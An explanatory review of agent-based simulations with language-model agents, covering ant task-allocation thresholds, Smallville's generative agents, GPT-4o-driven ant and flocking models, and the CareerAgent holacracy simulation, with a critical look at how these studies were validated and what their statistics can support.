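# Simulating task allocation and coordination with language-model agents

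## How a simulation with language-model agents works

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many separate decision-makers, called agents, act and interact, and the modeller observes the patterns that result. The agents may represent ants, drivers, employees or whole firms. Traditionally, the modeller wrote each agent's behaviour as conditions or formulas. Many newer models use a large language model (LLM) for part of this behaviour. An LLM is a program trained on very large collections of text that generates likely continuations of its input. Researchers use these LLM agents to study, among other things, how a group divides its work, who learns what from whom, and whether separate efforts fit together.

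*Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) divides an agent-based model into agents, an environment and interactions. Each agent has its own attributes and its own way of making decisions. The environment is the space the agents act in, along with outside conditions such as weather or prices. The model usually has no equation for the group as a whole. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for instance, two kinds of household live on a grid, and a household moves when too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours can produce a sharply divided town, although no rule requires division.

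Schelling's model shows that a mild preference for similar neighbours is enough to produce segregation, but it does not forecast what will happen in any actual town. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, stresses this difference between explaining and predicting, and lists sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model. How much checking a model needs also depends on its purpose. A simulation meant to forecast how a particular firm will respond to a reorganisation has to resemble that firm closely, while one meant to show that a mechanism could work needs less checking.

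### An explicit rule: the response threshold

Ant colonies divide nursing, foraging and other jobs among their workers without a foreman, and biologists have a compact rule for how an individual might choose. Each task gives off a stimulus of strength s, such as the begging of hungry larvae. Each worker has a threshold θ for that task. In the version that Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg, in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, used in 1998, a worker takes up the task with probability

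P = s² / (s² + θ²)

With s = 5 and θ = 5, this gives 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.5. An ant with θ = 10 facing the same need has a probability of 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2. If the need doubles to 10, the probabilities rise to 0.8 and 0.5.

Feedback completes the model. The stimulus grows by a fixed amount in each period and falls as more workers attend to the task. With ten idle ants, five at each threshold, an average of 3.5 start work when s = 5. If the five more responsive ants are removed, the average drops to one and the stimulus rises. Once it reaches about 15, the five remaining ants also supply 3.5 workers on average, so the colony has a reserve without anyone organising it. Bonabeau, Deneubourg and Theraulaz showed that fixed thresholds of this sort account for experimental observations that the biologist Edward O. Wilson published in 1984.

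Theraulaz and his co-authors then let a worker's threshold for a task fall when it did the task and rise when it didn't. They started five identical workers at a threshold of 500 for each of two tasks, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. Doing a task lowered the threshold ten times as fast as not doing it raised it. Three workers specialized in one task and spent about 55% of their time on it. The other two specialized in the second task and spent about 80% of their time on it. Practice had amplified small random differences in what each worker encountered into a lasting division of labour.

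### From bidding protocols to a simulated town

By then, computer scientists had been writing procedures for task allocation for nearly two decades. In the contract net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, a machine with a job to hand out announces it to the others. Machines able to do the job send bids, and the announcer awards the contract to the machine whose bid it rates best. The winner may split the job and announce the parts in the same way.

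James March's 1991 model of organisational learning represents beliefs rather than jobs. Reality in the model is a list of items, each either +1 or −1, and every member of the organisation holds a belief about each item or has no opinion. The organisation also has beliefs, held in its accumulated rules and procedures, which March called its code. Members gradually adopt the code's beliefs, while the code changes to reflect the beliefs of members who are more accurate than it is. March found that the organisation's beliefs became more accurate when members learned slowly, because members who conform quickly give up their dissenting beliefs before the code can incorporate the correct ones.

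An agent in these models can do only what its designer wrote down. A bid has a fixed format and a belief is a number. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) loosened that limit by using a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to generate the behaviour of 25 characters in Smallville, a simulated town in the style of The Sims. Each character began as one paragraph describing its occupation, traits and relationships. Park and colleagues caution that verbs such as "go" and "decide" are shorthand when applied to these agents and do not imply human-like agency. The same caution applies to every simulation of this kind.

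Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, describe later platforms that simulated more than 10,000 agents or tied the agents to explicit road networks and land-use models. Most modellers have used LLMs inside the agents, as Park's team did. The review *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) covered 22 studies, of which 20 used the LLM to implement the simulation, chiefly in this way. According to the review, LLMs can cope with loosely structured situations and tacit social norms that are hard to write as rules, but modellers cannot inspect an LLM's reasoning as they can inspect a threshold.

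### One step of the loop

An LLM by itself only turns text into text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the ordinary code around it the "harness". This code builds the prompts, processes the answers and keeps track of the state. A simulation adds a world for the agents to act in. One time step in Smallville runs roughly as follows.

1. Code describes the situation. A server keeps a record of each agent's location, current action and the object it is using. It sends each agent the people and objects within a preset visual range, and it turns the map into sentences such as "there is a stove in the kitchen". The harness then assembles a prompt, the text that goes to the language model, from a summary of the character, the time, the latest observation and any relevant memories.
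2. The language model replies. In one example the prompt states that John Lin, a pharmacist, has seen his son Eddy out walking, and asks whether John should react. The reply suggests that he could ask Eddy about the music he is composing.
3. Code and model together turn the reply into an action that the world permits. A phrase like "take a short walk" names no place on the map. The code therefore offers the model a list of areas the character knows about, then the subareas of whichever one it picks, and so on down to a single location. A conventional path-finding algorithm moves the character there.
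4. The world changes. Code records the new position. If the action involves an object, another prompt asks the model what state the object is now in, so that when Isabella Rodriguez makes an espresso at the café, the coffee machine goes from "off" to "brewing coffee".
5. Code writes memory. The event enters the agent's memory stream, a dated list of sentences, and the loop starts again.

In the fourth step, the language model produces the characters' choices and some of the physics, which is more than it would do in many other simulations. Taillandier and colleagues point out that in a purely textual design, the same model both proposes an action and implicitly determines whether it is possible. The usual remedy is a separate component that checks an action's preconditions and applies its consequences.

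A simulation has to select which memories to put in a prompt, because an agent's whole record would not fit. Smallville's code scores each memory on recency, importance and relevance, each rescaled to between 0 and 1 and weighted equally. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory, so before rescaling it is about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. The language model rates each event's importance from 1 to 10 when it happens; tidying a room got a 2 and asking a crush on a date got an 8. Relevance is the similarity between numerical representations of the memory and the present situation. The code adds the highest-scoring memories to the prompt until it is full.

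Two further routines add to the same list. When the importance of recent events sums to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the harness asks the model for higher-level conclusions about what the agent has experienced and stores these "reflections" as new memories. It also asks for a plan of the day and breaks that plan into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, a student character prompted moment by moment ate lunch at 12, at 12:30 and again at 1. (Shachi, one of the general-purpose frameworks that came later, sorts such parts into a standard list of agent components.)

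### Where the rules can sit

A simulation that replaces a formula with a language model still has rules. The modeller chooses whether to put them in the environment, the prompt, or the learning rule that updates memory, trust or skill.

Whether a rule is in the prompt or in the environment affects how reliably agents follow it. In Smallville, the college dormitory had a bathroom for one person, but some agents walked in while another was using it, presumably because dormitory bathrooms in the model's training text usually hold several people. A few agents also entered shops after closing time. Park and colleagues suggest adding such norms to the description of the place, for example by calling it a "one-person bathroom". That puts the rule in the prompt, and the model will probably follow it. If the server instead refused entry to an occupied room, the second agent would stay outside whatever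 the model replied.

Prompt rules are easy to write but sensitive to wording. *Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Ghaffarzadegan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) combined an explicit model of interactions with an LLM to simulate how a social norm spreads through an organisation, and tested how much the results changed when the prompt changed. The underlying model also has tendencies that the prompt doesn't specify. In Park and colleagues' simulation, Isabella was planning a party and rarely said no to other characters' suggestions, even unsuitable ones such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. This is a serious confounder in simulations of teamwork, since agents may cooperate because training made the model agreeable.

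A learning rule determines how past results affect later choices. In the ant model, it is a formula that lowers a threshold after practice. In Smallville, it is the retrieval score together with the reflection routine. Models of organisations often keep a number for trust or skill and adjust it after each success or failure. If code uses this number to bar an agent from delegating to a distrusted colleague, it works as a hard constraint, but if the harness only prints it in the prompt, it may affect the language model's choices a great deal or not at all.

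Modellers can also split a single decision between the language model, code and the environment. Taillandier and colleagues describe a hypothetical farmer deciding how much to irrigate during a drought. A small language model estimates three numbers between 0 and 1, for the farmer's attitude to irrigating, the pressure from neighbours, and the farmer's sense of being able to manage. Code takes a weighted average of the three and multiplies it by the crop's water requirement to get a proposed volume. The environment then caps that volume if the pond is empty or the farmer's water rights are suspended. Modellers can inspect the weights and calibrate them against surveys or water meters, but they cannot see how the language model arrived at its three estimates.

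### Task allocation, information flow and coordination

A simulation's record of which agent did which piece of work shows how tasks were allocated. The allocation can be made by a formula, as with the ants, by an exchange of bids, by an order from an agent with authority, or by a free-text request. In Smallville, the agents' opening descriptions gave their occupations, and the agents arranged smaller jobs in conversation. For example, Isabella asked her friend Maria to help decorate the café, and Maria agreed. To find out whether a lasting division of labour has formed, a modeller can measure how unevenly agents spend their time across tasks and whether those who did most of a task in one period also do most of it in the next.

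Information flow depends on each agent having its own memory. An agent knows what it started with, what it has seen and what others have told it, and its knowledge of a place goes out of date once it leaves. Researchers can therefore trace how a single fact spreads. At the start, only Isabella knew about her Valentine's Day party, and only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor. After two game days, the researchers questioned all 25 agents and, to rule out invented answers, traced every claim of knowledge back to a conversation in the agent's memory. Thirteen agents knew about the party and eight knew about the candidacy. Over the same two days, the share of pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74.

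Coordination requires agents to have the relevant knowledge and to fit their separate actions together. They can do this by sending messages, agreeing on plans, following an authority, or responding to traces that others leave in the environment. The party needed guests who had heard about it and planned to be at the café at the right time. Twelve agents had heard from Isabella or from others, and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited conflicting commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. A head count at the café could not have shown that those four were absent because they hadn't planned to go, rather than because they hadn't heard about the party.

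### Kinds of validation

Validation means checking whether a simulation matches what it is meant to represent well enough for its intended use. The term covers several different checks. Taillandier and colleagues call validation a central bottleneck for LLM-based simulation.

Face validity is the judgement that simulated behaviour looks believable, made without comparing it to measured behaviour. Park and colleagues tested Smallville this way. One hundred people watched a replay of an agent's life and ranked different answers to interview questions put to that agent. The answers came from the full system, from ablations (versions with components removed), and from crowdworkers writing in character. On a rating scale derived from the rankings, the full system scored 29.89. It scored 26.88 without reflection and 25.64 without reflection or planning. The crowdworkers scored 22.95, and a version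 with no access to the memory stream scored 21.21. This is good evidence that each component makes an agent's answers more convincing. The study did not compare Smallville with data from real towns, so it provides no evidence about how news travels or how people organise parties there. Readers also tend to think fluent text is more accurate than it is, which gives LLM agents an advantage on this test over agents that follow a threshold formula.

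Matching individual behaviour means comparing an agent's choices with those of particular people or animals in comparable situations. Matching group-level patterns means comparing totals, averages or distributions, such as how far a rumour spread or how unevenly a team divided its work. Agreement at group level does not prove that individuals behave as the model assumes, because different individual rules can produce the same total. One way to reduce this problem is to require the model to reproduce several patterns at once, at more than one level.

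Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) tested the threshold rule in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*. They tracked individual behaviour in 120 colonies of the clonal raider ant, whose workers are nearly identical genetically, which lets experimenters control the makeup of each colony. They used each ant's tendency to roam from the nest as a proxy for foraging rather than nursing. A model in which two types of ant differ only in their thresholds predicts that all colonies will show the same average behaviour, because they all face the same amount of work, and that the two types will behave less alike when mixed. Average behaviour differed, however, between colonies of different genotypes and of different ages. Mixing two genotypes made the ants behave more alike, mixing ages had no detectable effect, and only mixing body sizes made the types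 behave less alike. The model could reproduce all of these patterns once it also allowed workers to differ in efficiency and larvae to differ in the demand they create. The threshold rule had fitted earlier experiments well, but data on individual ants in many kinds of colony showed that it was only part of the mechanism.

A result is robust if it persists under changes that should not affect it. For LLM agents, Taillandier and colleagues ask that a pattern persist across random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a run's chance events), across rewordings of the prompt that keep its meaning, and across different underlying models. A pattern that only one model produces may just reflect how its developer trained it. These checks are slow and expensive. Ulrich's team ran 100 simulated colonies of each composition for 10,000 time steps each, whereas simulating two days in the life of 25 Smallville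 agents took several days and cost thousands of dollars, and the party figures come from that one run.

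## An ant colony whose rules are written in a prompt

One way to learn what a language model contributes to a simulation is to put it into a model that researchers already understand. In *Multi-agent systems powered by large language models*, Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum (2025) did this with Uri Wilensky's model of foraging ants, which comes with NetLogo, an agent-based modeling platform popular in teaching. They replaced the ants' code with prompts to GPT-4o and compared how much food the two kinds of colony brought home.

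### How a trail coordinates ants

The ants live on a grid with a nest at the centre and three piles of food. They exchange no messages and coordinate through pheromone, a chemical they leave on the ground. An ant carrying food deposits pheromone at each step on its way home. Other ants that come across it turn toward wherever it is strongest, which tends to lead them to the food, and they add to the trail when they return. The pheromone also spreads and evaporates, so a trail disappears unless ants keep renewing it. According to the notes for NetLogo's *Ants*, the colony generally uses up the nearest pile first. The trail to that pile then fades, freeing ants to work on the others. Distant piles need more ants to sustain a trail, because more of the pheromone disappears between one ant and the next.

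In the source code on Modeling Commons, a site for sharing NetLogo models, each ant follows a few simple rules. If an ant without food is standing on some, it picks up one unit and turns around. If there is no food but a moderate amount of pheromone, it compares the pheromone straight ahead with that 45 degrees to either side and turns toward the strongest. An ant carrying food does the same with a "nest scent" that weakens steadily with distance from the nest, and it drops the food when it arrives. Every ant then turns by a small random angle and takes a step.

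This makes a good benchmark because the rules are short, the colony's behaviour is familiar, and anyone can run the coded version many times for comparison. But it tests only the software. NetLogo's notes call the nest scent a "trick" and say real ants find their way home in various ways, so a colony that matches the NetLogo model may still be a poor model of ants.

### Nine versions of the prompt

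At each step, NetLogo sends GPT-4o standing instructions and a description of one ant's surroundings. GPT-4o replies with a few actions, and NetLogo carries them out. The ants have no memory of earlier calls.

The first prompt gave the ants general instructions to find food, mark the way to it with pheromone, and use the nest scent to get home. The ants didn't forage as a colony. Some moved away from the stronger scent, some released pheromone at unexpected moments, and others wandered. The researchers then revised the prompt eight times, each time after watching the ants and identifying a fault. GPT-4o's comments on ambiguities in the prompt guided some of the changes.

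Versions 2 to 4 of the prompt added missing rules. Ants carrying food were to prioritize nest scent over pheromone, and ants without food were to head for the strongest pheromone. The researchers also began stating each ant's condition in words, because some ants had failed to pick up food or drop it at the nest. The ants still followed the scents erratically and loitered near the nest.

Earlier versions of the prompt gave the strength of each scent as a number. Version 5 gave a direction instead, such as "Stronger Nest Scent: Left", and the ants followed scents much more consistently. In the code that Jimenez-Romero (2025) posted for *Ants GPT*, ordinary Python code compares the three readings and puts "Left", "Right" or "Front" into the prompt, or "None" if there is no pheromone. The ants improved partly because GPT-4o no longer had to do the comparison.

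Version 6 had ants release pheromone on food sources and while carrying food, which strengthened the trails. Ants without food had sometimes followed the nest scent home for no reason. Version 7 stopped this by adding one word, "only", to the prompt, so that ants used the nest scent only when carrying food.

Version 8 dealt with the loitering by having ants move away from the nest and turn at random when they had no food and sensed no pheromone. They explored further, but their turns were noticeably biased. This isn't surprising, since the researchers report running GPT-4o at temperature 0, which makes it give nearly the same reply to the same text, and an ant on empty ground receives much the same text at every step. (The posted code uses 0.1, which allows slightly more variation.) Version 9 therefore added "random" to the list of permitted turns. When GPT-4o chooses it, NetLogo picks left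 or right with equal probability.

An ant carrying food some way from the nest, with the nest scent strongest to its left, illustrates how the final prompt works. The standing instructions tell GPT-4o that it is an ant in a two-dimensional simulation, list the rules, and ask for a short reply with five fields. The description for this step gives the directions of the strongest pheromone and the nest scent, the amount of food on the spot, and the fact that the ant is away from the nest and carrying food. A reply that follows the rules sets "move forward" and "drop pheromone" to true, "rotate" to left, and "pick up food" and "drop food" to false.

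### Following rules and finding them

By version 9, the prompt contained most of Wilensky's rules in English, and NetLogo was still doing part of the work.

| Situation | Coded ant | Instruction in the final prompt | What ordinary code still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No food carried, food here | Picks up one unit and turns round | Pick up food | Checks that there is food and that the ant has no load |
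| No food carried, pheromone nearby | Turns toward the strongest pheromone | Follow the highest pheromone | Compares the three readings |
| No food carried, no pheromone | Swerves at random and moves on | Move away from the nest and turn randomly | Picks left or right |
| Carrying food, away from the nest | Deposits pheromone and turns toward the nest scent | Release pheromone and follow the nest scent | Compares the three readings |
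| Carrying food, at the nest | Drops the food and turns round | Release food at the nest | Checks that the ant is at the nest and has a load |

The main addition is the instruction to move away from the nest. Coded ants do not need this instruction because their random swerving carries them outward.

If colonies of the two kinds perform alike, GPT-4o can carry out a short list of written rules thousands of times without straying far enough to disrupt the colony. That reliability is notable because some characters in Smallville walked into bathrooms that were already occupied. Similar performance doesn't show that GPT-4o can work out how a colony should forage. In the first version, GPT-4o had only the goal and the materials, and the colony failed. That failure is hard to interpret because the first version also gave the scents as numbers. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues did not report retrying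 the vague instruction with directional cues, so some of the rules they added later may have been unnecessary.

Another study suggests that the rules in the prompt matter. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) tested LLMs on swarm tasks in which each agent could perceive only its immediate surroundings and communicate only in limited ways. The models showed early signs of coordination but generally struggled to act together as robustly as natural swarms do.

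Tuning a prompt until the agents reproduce a known result is also a problem. The researchers knew what a foraging colony should look like and stopped revising the prompt when they saw one. A better test would keep the prompt fixed and change the environment, for example by putting two food piles at the same distance from the nest, as NetLogo's notes suggest. Real colonies typically exploit one pile and then the other in that case, and the researchers did not aim for that pattern in any of the nine revisions.

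### Three colonies compared

Jimenez-Romero and colleagues simulated three colonies of ten ants for 1,000 steps. One had only coded ants, one had only GPT-4o ants, and one had five of each. They ran each colony five times with different random seeds.

| Colony | Food collected, mean | Standard deviation across runs | Mean steps home from nearest pile | Mean steps home from farthest pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
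| Coded | about 85 | about 20 | 21.0 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4o | about 85 | about 7 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Mixed | about 95 | about 12 | 22.0 | 38.8 |

The coded and GPT-4o colonies collected almost the same amount of food on average, and the coded ants took slightly fewer steps to get home. GPT-4o colonies varied much less from run to run. Coded ants were less predictable in how long they took to find food. One took 720 steps to find the second pile, while the slowest GPT-4o ant took 299.

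Jimenez-Romero and colleagues suggest that mixed colonies did better because coded rules handle routine foraging efficiently while the LLM's exploration adapts to uncertainty, though they say the advantage needs further investigation. With five runs per colony and this much variation, the standard error of the difference is about 10 units between mixed and coded colonies and about 6 between mixed and GPT-4o colonies, so a lead of 10 units could easily be chance.

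The published statistics make the results look more certain, with p-values close to zero for the mixed colonies. But the Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares groups by ranking their results, cannot give a p-value below about 0.009 for two groups of five runs. The reported effect size doesn't match the final totals either. Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their typical standard deviation, is about 1 for the mixed and GPT-4o colonies when calculated from the totals in the table, but the reported figure is about 0.2. The tests probably pooled the food counts from every step of every run. Successive counts within a run are almost the same, so pooling them treats five runs as thousands of independent observations.

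It is also unclear how much the ants coordinated. The researchers stopped at 1,000 steps because of cost and time, although the food would have lasted about 2,000. They reported food totals and trip lengths, but not the order in which the colonies emptied the piles, which is the most recognisable pattern in the NetLogo model. They also did not run the simulation with the pheromone switched off. Ten ants that ignored each other would still bring back some food, so the experiment cannot show what the trails contributed without that comparison.

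The two kinds of ant also had different senses. In the posted code, GPT-4o ants sample the nest scent two patches away, while coded ants sample it one patch away. Only the coded ants ignore pheromone above a certain level. Later studies have controlled the comparison more tightly. *SocioVerse2* (2026) implements five classic models, including Schelling's, both as coded rules and as LLM prompts, with the same observations and actions in each version. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) leaves Schelling's model unchanged except for one agent, which uses an LLM to judge which neighbours are similar to it, so any change in the town must come from that judgement.

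### Flocking birds

In their second experiment, Jimenez-Romero and colleagues gave GPT-4o more to work out. They used NetLogo's version of Boids, Craig Reynolds's 1987 model of flocking, in which each bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, turns toward its neighbours' average heading, and moves toward their average position. The researchers call their prompt "knowledge-driven" because it names these principles without giving the calculations. The prompt in the published code (Jimenez-Romero 2025, *Flocking GPT*) does include the maximum turn for each principle and the minimum separation, but not how to combine the three. In NetLogo's version, a bird that is too close to its nearest neighbour only steers away, and otherwise it applies the other two rules.

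The researchers wrote five versions of the prompt, and most of the problems were with geometry. GPT-4o produced headings numerically similar to the correct ones but pointing the opposite way, until the researchers specified compass directions. It also made fewer errors when it had to write out its reasoning first than when it replied with only a number. A final instruction to turn by the shortest route fixed most of the remaining errors.

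Only five of the 30 birds used GPT-4o, and the researchers did not report a flock of only LLM birds. The GPT-4o birds kept to the edges, collided less and had fewer neighbours flying in roughly the same direction. They averaged 6.3 such neighbours, against 9.2 for the coded birds in the same flock and 11.4 in a flock of coded birds alone. The GPT-4o birds evidently joined the flocks, but 25 coded birds were there to hold those flocks together, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4o can produce flocking by itself. The difference in spacing is still informative because it appeared where the prompt left GPT-4o to weigh one principle against another.

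### Speed and solution quality

Each GPT-4o ant calls the model once per step, so a single run with ten ants takes 10,000 calls. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues found that a call took on the order of seconds, while a coded ant acts within milliseconds. Even at one second per call, a run would take nearly three hours. They could not simply switch to another model, because the several others they had tried before June 2024 behaved erratically and sometimes dropped food at random.

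In *LLM-Powered Swarms*, Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) timed classic and LLM-driven versions of two swarm algorithms. The first was Boids, with three birds, five steps and 30 trials. The LLM version used three prompts per bird per step, one for each Boids principle. It took 1,054 seconds, about 300 times as long as the classic version's 3.5 seconds, and did worse on cohesion and separation.

The second was ant colony optimization, a method for finding short routes that is modeled on ants' pheromone trails. Simulated ants chose repeatedly between a short path and a long one, and here the LLM version did better than the classic one. Over 18 iterations, its ants chose the short path 52% of the time in the early phase, 87% in the middle phase and 100% in the late phase. The classic version went from 61% to 72% to 73%. The LLM version also ended with a larger proportion of the pheromone on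 the short path, which was Rahman and colleagues' measure of solution quality.

The prompt accounts for much of this. It included the current phase and instructions to explore early in the run, start weighing the pheromone midway through, and exploit the better path late. An earlier prompt with only basic facts about the two paths produced no exploration. So the LLM was following a schedule that the researchers had written, which a programmer could add to the classic algorithm in a few lines. The classic algorithm also caught up when it ran for longer, choosing the short path about 98% of the time by 200 iterations.

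The classic version took 10.02 seconds for 30 trials of 18 iterations and 10.25 seconds for 30 trials of 500, so the extra 14,460 iterations added about a quarter of a second. Most of its time was evidently fixed overhead. The LLM version took 1,618 seconds for its 540 iterations, or about three seconds each. It took about 160 times as long as the classic version in the 18-iteration runs, but per additional iteration it was more than 100,000 times slower.

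That is a large overhead for rules that a modeller can already write down. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues expect LLM agents to be more worthwhile in simulations of social or economic behaviour, where decisions depend on context and broad knowledge. But in those simulations, modellers usually have no trusted coded version to tune a prompt against.

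## A company without managers: the CareerAgent simulation

Researchers who simulate a firm without a trusted set of coded rules to copy have to write the procedure themselves and then work out which results simply follow from it. CareerAgent shows how hard that second step can be. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) describe the simulation in *Generative Organizational Behavior Simulation using Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents*. They built it to study holacracy, a way of running a company without conventional managers, and asked how members' competence affects their stress, their work and the teams they form.

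### Holacracy and the simulated version

The software entrepreneur Brian Robertson devised holacracy. *Holacracy, a modern form of organizational governance* (Weirauch, Galliker and Elfering, 2023) cites a figure from holacracy's official website that more than 1,000 companies use it. A written constitution sets out the rules. A role is a named job with a purpose and a list of duties, and one person can hold several. A circle is a group of roles that serve a common purpose. People decide for themselves how to carry out their roles, as long as they keep to the constitution. At tactical meetings they report progress and ask each other to take on work, and at governance meetings they change the roles and policies.

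CareerAgent follows the rules of holacracy loosely. Under the constitution, a Circle Lead decides who fills each role, much as a manager would, and a governance proposal passes once no member has a valid objection left. In the simulation, members vote on who belongs to a circle, and the governance meeting assigns the roles. The results therefore concern a company that votes on its teams, which is not quite how companies practise holacracy.

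### From a task list to a team

Zhu and colleagues divide the simulation into construction, execution and evaluation. In the construction phase, the LLM creates the company's members from a description of its goal and industry, giving each a position, skills, experience and personality. Each member also has management competence, which covers managing oneself and making decisions, and functional competence, which covers the specialist knowledge the job requires. Both are "inherent" attributes, so members don't become more skilled through practice, whereas ants in the threshold model became more responsive to tasks they had done.

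The LLM also writes the week's tasks, whose total workload has to satisfy

N × 8 × 5 = M × W

where N is the number of members, each working eight hours a day for five days, M is the number of tasks and W is the hours each task requires. Zhu and colleagues don't state N, but they analyse 720 individual records from 36 runs, which implies 20 members per run. Twenty members supply 800 hours a week, so each of the four weekly tasks must need 200 hours. (Their sample task, to develop an algorithm for assessing job candidates, lists only 100.) The work exactly fills the time available. Five members working full time on each task would finish everything, but there is no slack if anyone spends an hour on something else.

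Next, the LLM picks a team for each task. Its input has five parts:

- the task
- the smallest and largest number of members the task may have
- the traits of everyone in the company, including competence
- the number of tasks each member already has
- a trust matrix, which is a table holding a trust value for each pair of members

The LLM returns a list of members but has no formula for weighing these inputs. If the best programmer already has two tasks, and a weaker one is free and gets on well with the team, the choice between them depends on the underlying model, which Zhu and colleagues do not name.

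A vote then adjusts the team. The LLM receives the task, the trust matrix and the proposed list, and returns a revised list. It does not receive competence or current workload at this step, so trust can influence the team a second time. Zhu and colleagues describe members voting, but their formula has a single LLM call that returns the outcome, with no separate ballot from each agent. Finally, in the governance meeting, another LLM call takes the task, the revised team and the members' traits and gives each member a role, such as coordinator or secretary.

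The company has no managers, but the LLM that allocates tasks does a manager's job and has information on everyone's competence, workload and relationships. It assigns people to tasks directly, whereas in TaskWeave, the simulation framework in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026), work passes down a hierarchy.

### Work, evaluation and trust

In the execution phase, the LLM writes a plan for each member, listing hours, tasks and partners. It bases the plan on the task, the team, the progress so far and the member's record of work. The framework merges overlapping plans, so that two members who both plan to talk to each other have one conversation instead of two. It then combines everyone's plans into a single schedule and carries it out. The LLM summarises the work, chats and meetings as memories for each member. Members "work" by accumulating hours, and nobody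 actually builds the algorithm for assessing job candidates.

After a week, the evaluation phase calculates how complete each task is:

completion = hours members spent on the task / hours the task requires

A member's own score is the average over the tasks they worked on. Someone on two 200-hour tasks that received 160 and 200 hours would have a score of (0.8 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.9.

The simulation uses these scores to update trust between members who worked together. Good scores raise it and poor scores lower it, and the new trust matrix is used in the next week's team selection and vote. Zhu and colleagues describe this rule only in words. They do not specify how much trust changes or what score counts as good, so a reader cannot tell whether a score of 0.9 would raise or lower trust. Because the score is based on hours, members gain trust when their tasks receive enough time, regardless of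 the quality of the work.

### Thirty-six companies

The researchers varied average management competence (high or low), average functional competence (high or low), and how much members differed in each (high, medium or low), giving 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 settings. They ran each setting once, for eight weeks with four tasks a week. They used linear regression to estimate how final-week outcomes changed with competence, both across the 36 companies and across the 720 individuals.

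| Outcome in week eight | Company averages: management, functional | R² | Individuals: management, functional | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | −8.417, −8.099 | 0.913 | −9.259, −6.479 | 0.095 |
| Completion | −0.080, −0.084 | 0.330 | +0.185, +0.550 | 0.121 |
| Number of circles | +0.020, +0.003 (neither significant) | 0.036 | +0.177, +0.558 | 0.134 |

Each coefficient is the change in the outcome for a one-point rise in that kind of competence, and R² is the share of the variation that the regression accounts for. More competent companies had less stress but completed slightly less of their work. More competent individuals also had less stress, but they completed more and joined more circles. Differences in competence among members had no significant effect on any company-level outcome.

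Zhu and colleagues' abstract and conclusion match the table on completion. In the introduction, they state the opposite, that average competence raises completion, and also claim that competent individuals join fewer circles.

### Stress: a result built into the model

In his lecture slides *Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation*, Guerra-Hernández (2024) distinguishes emergent results, which arise in complex and fairly unpredictable ways, from imposed results, which follow directly and predictably from a model's assumptions. He offers criteria rather than a strict test. For example, an emergent result is not just the sum of the individuals' properties, and it differs in type from individual-level results.

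The distinction matters because every simulation result follows from its assumptions. Schelling's divided town follows from his households' preferences, but no household wants a divided town, and most people would not guess the outcome from the rule. The fall in average stress in CareerAgent follows much more directly from its assumptions. Zhu and colleagues made a member's stress rise with workload and the number of decisions, by an amount that depends on competence. The workload equation also gives every company the same 40 hours of work per head. If competence makes members less sensitive to stress and the workload per head is the same everywhere, companies with more competent members will have lower average stress.

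The R² of 0.913 is therefore less impressive than it looks, because the regression has mostly recovered a rule that the designers wrote. The regression result is useful for verification, which *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) defines as ensuring that a model performs as its designers intended, but it provides no new evidence that competence protects employees from stress.

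### Completion: a possible artefact

The fall in completion is more surprising, and Zhu and colleagues emphasize it more. They suggest that competent members take on too many tasks, which makes them harder to coordinate. Their own regression gives this explanation little support, since members of more competent companies did not belong to significantly more circles.

The definition of completion suggests other explanations. If the company's figure is the average over four tasks of 200 hours each, it equals the total hours spent on tasks divided by 800. Competence doesn't affect this figure, because an expert's hour counts the same as a beginner's. Completion can fall only if members spend fewer hours on tasks or, if the code caps each task at 100%, if the LLM spreads the hours unevenly. For example, if six full-time members worked on one task and four on another, the first would get 240 hours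 and the second 160. The second would be 80% complete, and the company's average would fall to 95% even if the other tasks were finished.

The LLM might also plan shorter hours for people who seem highly competent, because they would work faster. That would be realistic, but CareerAgent would count the time saved as unfinished work. Total hours and the distribution of team sizes would help distinguish these possibilities, but Zhu and colleagues did not report them.

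If measuring work in hours did cause the finding, it is what Galán and colleagues call an artefact, a significant result caused by an accessory assumption that the developer wrongly thinks is irrelevant. Accessory assumptions are there only to make a model complete, whereas core assumptions are those the developer considers important to its purpose. One of their examples is a result that appears on a grid of square cells but disappears when the cells are hexagonal. CareerAgent had to measure work somehow, and hours were convenient. Repeating the 36 runs with output that depended on competence as well as time would show whether the result still appears.

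### Who gets the work

The rise in individual completion may come from the way the LLM assigns tasks. The individual coefficients for completion, 0.185 and 0.550, are almost the same as those for the number of circles, 0.177 and 0.558. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the two competence scores with their average, the coefficients for completion and the number of circles were both 0.740. There is no obvious reason for an average of completion ratios to track the number of teams a member joins so closely. If the reported figure were instead a sum over the member's tasks, it would largely measure how many teams the LLM had put that member on, which would explain the match.

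This would also explain why competence helps individuals but not companies. There are only four tasks a week, so a member whom the LLM prefers gets assignments that might have gone to someone else. Making everyone more competent doesn't create more tasks. Because the 20 members of a company compete for the same work, the 720 records are not independent, and the individual results are probably less certain than their p-values suggest.

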